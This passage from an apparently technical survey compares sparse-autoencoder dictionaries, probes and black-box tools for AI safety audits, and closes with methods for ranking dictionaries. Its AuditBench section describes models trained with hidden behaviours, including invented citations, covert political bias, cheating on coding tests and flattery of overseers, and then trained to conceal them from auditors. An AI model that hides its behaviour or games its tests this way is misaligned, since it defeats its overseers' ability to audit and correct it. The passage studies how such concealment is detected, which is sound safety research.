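SAE steering beat the same kind of steering applied directly to activations in most tests. The gap was large under PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers. When no utility measure was allowed to fall by more than 25 points, SAE steering reached a safety score of 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.18 for direct steering. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.34 and 0.22. But direct steering did better on Gemma-2-9B against attacks like those in the training data.

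Once the features and the strength are fixed, this SAE method adds one constant vector to every activation, which anyone could do without an SAE. The dictionary helped find that vector, but feature labels played no part in the search. On Llama, one top-ranked feature had a label about music artists and another had a label about healthy drinks. Because reconstruction error is an average, there is little reason to expect it to predict whether a dictionary will lead to a vector like this.

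### Detecting concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which an SAE should improve a probe. They took the 113 binary text-classification tasks mentioned earlier and made them harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In these conditions, an SAE code that already separates meaningful concepts might help a probe ignore noise. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including plain logistic regression, used the activation itself.

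The main test simulates a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. This is fairer than picking the winner on the test data. The test compares a practitioner who can choose SAE probes with one who can't. With plenty of balanced data, the first practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the second. With few examples or unequal classes, access to SAE probes made no meaningful difference.

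Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data have changed, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression in those two cases. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

Part of the failure on changed data came from the rule for selecting features from the dictionary. One task was to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room", and the changed test data were in another language. The rule selected the eight features that differed most between the classes, which included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature whose description best matched the task raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment.

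Wu and colleagues tested the same methods on both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
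| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model toward it. Prompting means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept, or telling the model to include it.

The linear probe is almost the best detector in the table and the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and leaves the second alone. Both coordinates also have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear detector has weights proportional to $(1,-0.9)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise. The signal stays the same, while the standard deviation of the noise in the score falls from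 1 to 0.44. But adding $(1,-0.9)$ to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept never does. The difference in means is $(1,0)$, which detects less well but moves the activation as the concept would. This may partly explain the probe's poor steering, although in AxBench difference in means detected concepts as well as the probe did.

No method scores best on both detection and steering. Difference in means, ReFT-r1 and prompting are undominated. Difference in means dominates the probe and both SAE methods, though its lead over the probe is large in steering and not statistically significant in detection.

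The last two rows use the same dictionaries. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from the published labels. The test is fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Better detection did not improve steering.

Better labels can improve steering too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches on each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the steering scores on Gemma-2-9B came close to the score of about 0.6 that AxBench reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. SAEs had scored less than 0.2 on that model in AxBench. Both very sparse and denser SAEs worked, but prompting still worked better.

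When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used random features with their published labels, they got scores similar to AxBench's. The dictionaries could therefore do better than those low scores. But the improved scores are for the features that best matched a tag, and an auditor looking for a particular concept may not find a feature that matches it.

Plain probes aren't a safe standard either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while only the test data pair 1 with 3. If there are more concepts than entries in the activation, combinations that need different labels can produce the same activation, and then no linear probe can label them all correctly. SAEs also fail on such data. The paper proposes a better way to infer which concepts are active, rather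 than a return to linear probes.

### Finding hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools in a setting closer to a real safety audit, where the auditor isn't told what to look for. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour.

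The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO. SFT used only examples of good answers. KTO also penalized confessions and produced models that concealed their behaviour better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

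With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has the model continue plain text, outside the usual chat format, from many varied openings written by a second model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are black-box tools, which use only the model's text. Without the second model to write the inputs, the same techniques gave 34.5–35.0%, no better than chat.

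The five white-box tools read or change activations. The SAE tool lists the features active on 50 fixed prompts, after a language model has filtered out features that look like noise. It gave little benefit on any type of model. The table compares the average for all five white-box tools with chat alone.

| | Learned from documents | Learned from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT against confession | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | about 34% either way |
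| KTO against confession | 3.5 points lower | 3.8 points lower |

On average, white-box tools help in only one cell. The two losses may be due to chance, since each cell has only 224 chat-only runs and the standard error of a difference could be as high as 3.5 points.

The best black-box tool's success rate also depends on the target. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the conversation-trained models. An auditor who doesn't know how a flaw arose has reason to look at the worst case, as the E-criterion does. On the hardest targets, the conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone.

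Single behaviours show the same pattern. One tool supplies summaries of conversations recorded by Petri, an automated tester. With this tool, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, so the two configurations are incomparable.

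SAEs had one clear success, on a document-trained model that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, and the SAE tool revealed it in 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, revealed it in 14, and two of the black-box tools each revealed it in 15. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A black-box tool that has the model write the user's messages revealed that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

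### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. In one test, a language model guessed the behaviour at once from a fixed set of a tool's outputs. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each output was a strong clue. Some tools did well in such tests but failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap matters for tool design because the researchers had used the clue test to choose settings, such as how strictly to filter the SAE features.

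One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, a drop far too large to be chance. The tool shows the steered answer next to the normal one, so the agent still had everything that chat provides and could have ignored the steered answer. The loss must therefore have come from how the agent used the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how agents use the tools. Agents often leave a good tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the opening words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

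Noisy tools can also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to check ideas from the summaries.

Finally, a clue is easier to recognize when you already know the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The judge knows what to look for, so its test doesn't measure how hard it is to work out the answer from such a hint.

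Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their ranking therefore partly reflects which tools this agent could use.

### Lost information or poor use?

A probe trained on the whole code can show whether a dictionary has lost a concept or split it among many features. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) trained such probes for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. For recognizing strands, one of the basic shapes within a protein, a probe on the activations had an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single SAE feature had 0.51. But in the main part of the network, a probe on all the features together recovered about 97% of the activation probe's F1 on such concepts, so the information was still in the code, spread over many features.

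In the part of the network that generates the final structure, the same kind of probe recovered only about 82%. The dictionary had probably lost some information there, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to recover.

A gap between the scores of a supervised classifier and a feature dictionary can be hard to interpret. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a supervised classifier on image activations reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one design and 0.752 for another. The two approaches didn't have equal access to labels, so the gap may mean that the dictionaries lost information or that their features were combined poorly.

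AuditBench leaves the same doubt about its SAEs. In the programming example, the clue was visible and the agent missed it. Elsewhere the dictionary may be the problem, because the SAEs were made for the original Llama model and may have no feature for a behaviour that later training added. The prompts could also be the problem. If a model behaves oddly only when talking to an Anthropic researcher, its activations on 50 general prompts may contain no trace of that behaviour, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not reveal it.

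## How should a dictionary be chosen when none dominates?

An auditor who compares two real dictionaries will usually find that each is better for some audits. The auditor can then state how much weight each audit gets, choose a dictionary that does reasonably well across a range of possible weights, publish a shortlist, or keep more than one dictionary.

### Declaring the weights

The most direct solution is to write down a task weighting $W$ and choose the dictionary with the smallest $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$. For the dictionaries $P$, $Q$ and $R$ that illustrated the optimal-design criteria, the error matrices are diagonal, so the only thing that matters is the share $\omega$ of the weight on the first coordinate. The average errors are

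$$P:\ 4-3.9\,\omega,\qquad Q:\ 1.5,\qquad R:\ 2-1.5\,\omega .$$

$Q$ has the lowest error when $\omega$ is below 1/3, $R$ when it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and $P$ when it is above 5/6. An auditor who is confident that $\omega$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 can therefore choose $R$ without knowing the exact weight.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, map how the comparison of image models changes with the weight given to each category of task. Their maps use the standard error of the difference between the two leading models, so that readers don't mistake a narrow lead for a clear one. They found that a model with a poor overall rank can be the best when certain tasks get more weight.

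*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot control systems, recommends the simpler check of ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. This is a useful minimum, but three sets can miss a boundary. For example, a check with $\omega$ at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 finds no reversal because $R$ wins each time. An auditor can easily compute the exact boundaries for a short list of dictionaries.

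Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *StoreBench* (2026) scores AI agents on business results, reliability and continuity as they run an online shop. The top four models and the last one kept their ranks under three weightings. This is because, as the published averages imply, the top four come in the same order on business results and on reliability, and their continuity scores are nearly equal. The leader comes close to dominating the rest, so almost any weighting would select it.

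### Guarding against a range of weights

Suppose the auditor knows only that $\omega$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The average error is linear in $\omega$, so it is largest at one end of the range. The largest errors are 2.83 for $P$, 1.5 for $Q$ and 1.55 for $R$, so a worst-case rule selects $Q$. That choice is questionable because $R$ has a lower error than $Q$ over 94% of the range. At $\omega=0.9$, the error is 0.65 for $R$ and 1.5 for $Q$.

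An alternative is to minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between a dictionary's error and the lowest error available under the same weights. Over this range, the largest regret is 1.33 for $P$, 1.01 for $Q$ and 0.16 for $R$, so $R$ is the best choice by this criterion. However, a dictionary's regret depends on which other dictionaries are being compared.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nobody can give a range for every weight. A cap is easier to state. If no direction may hold more than $1/m$ of the total weight, the worst average error is

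$$\max_{\substack{0\preceq W\preceq I/m\\ \operatorname{tr}W=1}}\operatorname{tr}(WV)=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}{m},$$

the average of the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $V$. To see why, write $W$ in coordinates along the eigenvectors of $V$. Then $\operatorname{tr}(WV)=\sum_i d_i\lambda_i$, where the diagonal entries $d_i$ of $W$ lie between 0 and $1/m$ and add up to one. The sum is largest when each of the $m$ worst directions gets $1/m$.

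With $m=1$ this is the E-criterion, and with $m$ equal to the number of dimensions it ranks dictionaries as the A-criterion does. If one dictionary has eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1 and another has 3, 3, 3 and 1, the second is better for $m=1$, the two tie at $m=2$, and the first is better for $m=3$ and $m=4$. For GPT-2 small, setting $m=50$ would cap the weight on any single direction at 2%. If one dictionary has the lower average for every $m$, the auditor doesn't have to choose a cap.

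### A dictionary that no weighting selects

Now add a fourth dictionary with the error matrix

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&1.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

None of the others dominates this dictionary, because $P$ and $R$ have larger errors on the second coordinate and $Q$ has a larger error on the first. Yet no task weighting selects it, because its average error, $1.75-0.65\,\omega$, is lower than $R$'s only when $\omega$ is below 0.29 and lower than $Q$'s only when $\omega$ is above 0.38.

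We can see why no weighted average selects $S$ by plotting each dictionary as a point, with its error on the first coordinate on the horizontal axis and its error on the second on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As the average falls, the line slides towards the origin, and the best dictionary is the last point it passes. Depending on the weights, that can be $Q$, at (1.5, 1.5), or $R$, at (0.5, 2). $S$ lies just above the segment that joins them, which passes through (1.1, 1.7), so the line always passes $S$ before it has passed both $Q$ and $R$.

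An auditor can also reach the point (1.1, 1.7) in practice by using $Q$ on a random 60% of tokens and $R$ on the rest, which does at least as well as $S$ on every readout. In general, no weighting makes a dictionary the sole winner if and only if some mixture of the others is at least as good for every audit. But people who are about to spend months labelling the features of a single dictionary can't use a mixture, and for them $S$ may be a sensible compromise.

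A weighted worst-case rule can select $S$. Each dictionary's score is the larger of its error on the second coordinate and 1.5 times its error on the first. The scores are 1.75 for $S$, 2 for $R$, 2.25 for $Q$ and 4 for $P$. $S$ has the lowest score for any multiplier between about 1.17 and 1.82. This works because points with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into the dent between $Q$ and $R$.

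This rule is the E-criterion after a change of units, and with suitable units it can select any undominated dictionary whose error matrix is invertible. The activations can be rescaled so that this dictionary's error matrix becomes the identity, whose largest eigenvalue is 1. Another dictionary can match that score only if none of its rescaled eigenvalues exceeds 1, in which case it is at least as good on every readout. Anyone who chooses the units should therefore have to justify them as carefully as a task weighting.

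### Publishing a shortlist

An auditor who doesn't want to choose weights for other people can publish the undominated set. *PerfArena* (2026) does this for language models, comparing them by the speed, energy use and memory use of the code they write. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one metric and significantly worse on none. GPT-6 Astra was the only undominated model in both of the benchmark's competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 would also have been undominated without the peak-memory metric.

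Treating every nonsignificant difference as a tie keeps small fluctuations from breaking dominance, but it can also hide real losses. A dominated model may therefore still be better under some weightings, although *PerfArena* concludes that it is inferior under all of them. Suppose one model's code is reliably 1% faster and seems to use 20% more memory, but the memory measurements are too noisy for that difference to be significant. The faster model counts as dominant, though a user who is short of memory should probably choose the other.

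For error matrices, the greater problem is that the shortlist may be as long as the original list, because one dictionary rarely dominates another over thousands of directions. The auditor can shorten it by requiring domination only on a set of named audits or over a limited range of weights. For example, only $R$ remains when $\omega$ is between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Keeping several dictionaries

An auditor who keeps both $P$ and $Q$ can read the first coordinate from $P$ with an error of 0.1 and the second from $Q$ with an error of 1.5. No single dictionary on the list achieves both errors. $R$ would help with readouts that combine the coordinates. $S$ wouldn't help with any single readout, because a unit-length readout with first entry $u_1$ has the same error as a weighting with $\omega=u_1^2$.

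Averaging two reconstructions can also work better than using either alone. If their errors on a readout average to zero and are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1.5 and 2, the best weighted average has a mean squared error of 0.86. But two SAEs trained on the same activations probably miss many of the same rare features, so the gain is likely to be smaller in practice.

Using a second dictionary may take more work than training it, because someone has to label and check its features and set its thresholds. False alarms from the two dictionaries also add up. More evidence can make an auditor perform worse, as it did for the AuditBench agents whose extra tool steered the model towards honesty. The auditor should decide in advance which dictionary to consult for which question.

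If the auditor can name the concept, adding a probe on the raw activation may be better than adding a second dictionary. The probe requires labelled examples, but there are no new features to interpret.

### Voting with metrics

The columns of a benchmark table have no common unit. One way around this is to keep only the ranking in each column and combine the rankings as in an election, with metrics as voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what can go wrong. These are the rankings of three language models on questions about formal logic:

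| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, so majority voting produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects in the benchmark, MMLU.

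Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then change the order of those already ranked. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

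- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and averaging ranks fails the last.

Gordienko and colleagues relax the first condition, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For example, majority voting works when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. This means the candidates can be placed in a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. If each weighting is treated as a voter, $P$, $Q$ and $R$ satisfy this in the order $Q$, $R$, $P$, because $R$ is never the worst of the three.

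On MMLU, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time across many combinations of models and metrics, compared with 67% for random rankings. But four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy, and the figure fell to 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. The method therefore works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is when an auditor least needs help combining them.

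If majority voting doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate that beats every other one. If there isn't one, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. On 80 other datasets, voting gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for 21 more, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. Winners are also more stable than rankings. When they resampled the MMLU questions, the winner stayed the same in 87% of samples and the full ranking in 76%.

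Voting still ignores the size of each difference. A dictionary wins the vote if it is barely better on five metrics and far worse on the other three. Two nearly identical metrics also count as two votes.

### What averages escape, and what they don't

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Averaging uses the scores themselves, and adding a dictionary to the list never changes the averages of the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain that the problem is then the metrics' scales. If scores run from 0.70 to 0.72 on one metric and from 0.1 to 0.4 on another, the ranking depends almost entirely on the second. Rescaling each metric by the best and worst scores in the pool evens out the ranges but makes the result depend on the pool again, as in the Othello study.

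Error matrices avoid the problem of scale, because all linear audits share a unit, but the auditor still has to choose $W$.

To find out how much such choices matter, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs between tasks. Sensitivity is the largest shift in the overall ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks all the differences between models on that task by the same factor, so it has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight.

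The two properties rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 in one version of the test. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs. The more varied OpenLLM leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the changes could reverse 54% of pairs. Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, they could reverse 13% of the OpenLLM pairs.

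Zhang and Hardt call this an inherent trade-off. For averages, it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If all tasks rank the models alike, changing the weights can't change the ranking, and the more the tasks disagree, the more the ranking depends on the weights. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore a poor reason to drop a task that measures something new.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a later version of the same leaderboard, with six scores for each of 4,576 models. When the scores were weighted at random, the leader changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Two of the six scores had a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights effectively counted one ability twice.

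They also proved a limit on what any positively weighted average can do. If two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the average can't have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both. In a selected group of 188 models, the scores for mathematics and multistep reasoning had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Among all the models the correlation was about 0.5, and the limit rises to 0.87. An average may therefore be adequate for sorting a wide field and much less so for choosing within a selected group. Darrin and colleagues' single score for embedders had the benefit of a wide field.

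### Ranking only some pairs

Arrow's other conditions can also be met together if the result may leave some pairs unranked. Pareto dominance meets them, but it often leaves many pairs unranked. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) ranks more of them with generalized stochastic dominance (GSD). One classifier dominates another if its expected utility over datasets is at least as high under every utility function that rewards better scores and respects the sizes of differences on metrics where those sizes are meaningful. The undominated set is never larger than the Pareto front.

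Their example shows where the extra rankings come from. Each entry gives a classifier's accuracy and training speed on a dataset.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Second classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Neither classifier is better on every dataset. But if we ignore which dataset each result came from, the two classifiers have the same results except that the second has 0.99 where the first has 0.96. The second is therefore the better choice for a new dataset of the same kind.

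This reasoning assumes that the datasets are interchangeable, much as the symmetry assumptions did for audits. That is reasonable when the datasets are a sample from a larger population. But the first classifier is far more accurate on dataset 4, so the assumption makes no sense if that dataset is the one that tests for requests to build weapons.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) used GSD to compare human writing with five ways of generating text, on 50 prompts. It combined an automatic score with ratings from two people, without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale equals the step from 4 to 5. This avoids weighting the three metrics against one another, but the automatic score is itself a weighted combination of fluency, coherence and diversity.

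*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) also allows near-domination, using a ratio that measures how badly a pair violates the full condition. This would suit an auditor who can accept a few small losses.

### When noise looks like a trade-off

If the auditor estimates a difference matrix from too few tokens, the matrix can have eigenvalues of both signs even when one dictionary dominates the other. Noise can also hide domination in a benchmark table, but it affects the smallest eigenvalue more because that eigenvalue comes from a search over every possible readout rather than a few metrics.

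As a rough example, suppose two SAEs for GPT-2 small have independent Gaussian errors that are equally large in every direction. With $n$ tokens, noise alone spreads the eigenvalues of the estimated difference to about $78/\sqrt n$ times the squared error per direction. If one SAE has 10% less error in every direction, the auditor needs about 600,000 tokens before the smallest eigenvalue is likely to have the right sign. For a 1% advantage, the auditor needs about 60 million. Testing both SAEs on the same tokens should reduce these numbers if their errors are similar, but rare large errors would increase them.

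The estimate of the smallest eigenvalue is also too low on average, because the same data determine which readout looks worst and how bad it looks. Resampling the tokens doesn't remove this bias, because each resample adds more noise. A better method is to find the worst readout on half of the documents and measure it on the other half. If the loss persists, it is real, but its disappearance doesn't prove domination, because the dictionary may still lose on some other readout.

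The mixed signs Deshpande reported are not sampling noise in this sense, because he computed each matrix exactly for a fixed group of tokens. But the targets on which a dictionary loses largely change from one training run to the next, so a designer comparing two training methods should mostly treat such losses as noise, while an auditor comparing two finished dictionaries should count them.

### What to report

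A comparison of two dictionaries should let readers with different purposes reach their own decision. The following procedure is enough for linear audits.

1. Before measuring anything, list the named audits, the weights or range of weights, and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. State whether the matrices describe frozen or refitted readouts, and give the units, the text and any ridge penalty. Use the same tokens for both dictionaries.
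3. Report the trace of the difference matrix and its largest and smallest eigenvalues. Describe the readouts at both extremes, for example by the texts on which they score highest.
4. Measure those extreme readouts again on documents that played no part in finding them, with intervals from resampling whole documents.
5. Give each dictionary's error on every named audit, beside the variance of that readout.
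6. Say at what weights the choice would change.

The difference $Q-R$ has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5, so for any readout of length one, choosing $R$ over $Q$ gains at most 1 and loses at most 0.5. The preferred choice changes when the second coordinate has two thirds of the weight.

Resampling should keep the two dictionaries' scores paired. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that if two scores have similar variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of what it would be if they were independent. Deshpande resampled his groups of tokens 10,000 times this way and got a 95% interval of 10.2% to 11.1% for the reduction in distortion in his first pair of SAEs. Supporting a claim about a training method also requires training more dictionaries with new seeds.

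The materiality threshold should depend on the decision being made, because an eigenvalue of −0.001 may be statistically certain and still irrelevant to that decision. Deshpande's threshold of 5% of the average distortion is convenient for counting targets, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a monitor will still work. If a monitor has to detect 80% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, a difference is material when it pushes detection below 80%.

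### One number or a profile?

The best argument for a single number is that researchers need a target to make progress. According to Chanin, SAE designs improve as researchers compare small changes, such as a new sparsity penalty, and build later work on whichever variant won. A profile with no winner gives them little to build on. It also makes selective reporting easier. If two dictionaries are equally good and each of eight independent metrics ranks one above the other at random, a designer has a 99.6% chance of winning on at least one metric and can advertise that one. Fixing a single score in advance prevents designers from choosing the metric after seeing the results.

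Choosing a dictionary involves weighting its qualities, even when the weights are unstated. Combining those qualities into a single score can hide the weights too. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a test in which agents speed up software on 498 tasks and the final score is a harmonic mean. The ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5–82.8% of the weight in that score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one near-total failure accounted for a third of the weight, and raising that task's score to 1 would have raised the overall score by about half. Penalizing failures so heavily may be right, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that this decided the ranking.

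The sensible approach is to give each dictionary a single score for a stated purpose and publish the component results with it. A designer could choose the task weights before training and also set a maximum error for each named audit, so that a better average can't offset a failure on one of them. Publishing the component results lets readers with other purposes recompute the score with their own weights, as they can with the *StoreBench* figures.

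A single number is least useful to an auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has named, because that auditor doesn't know the weights. A reasonable substitute is the capped worst case for several values of $m$ and a description of the readouts each dictionary handles worst. If one of those readouts responds to something that could plausibly be dangerous, the auditor has a reason to reject the dictionary or keep a second one for that direction.
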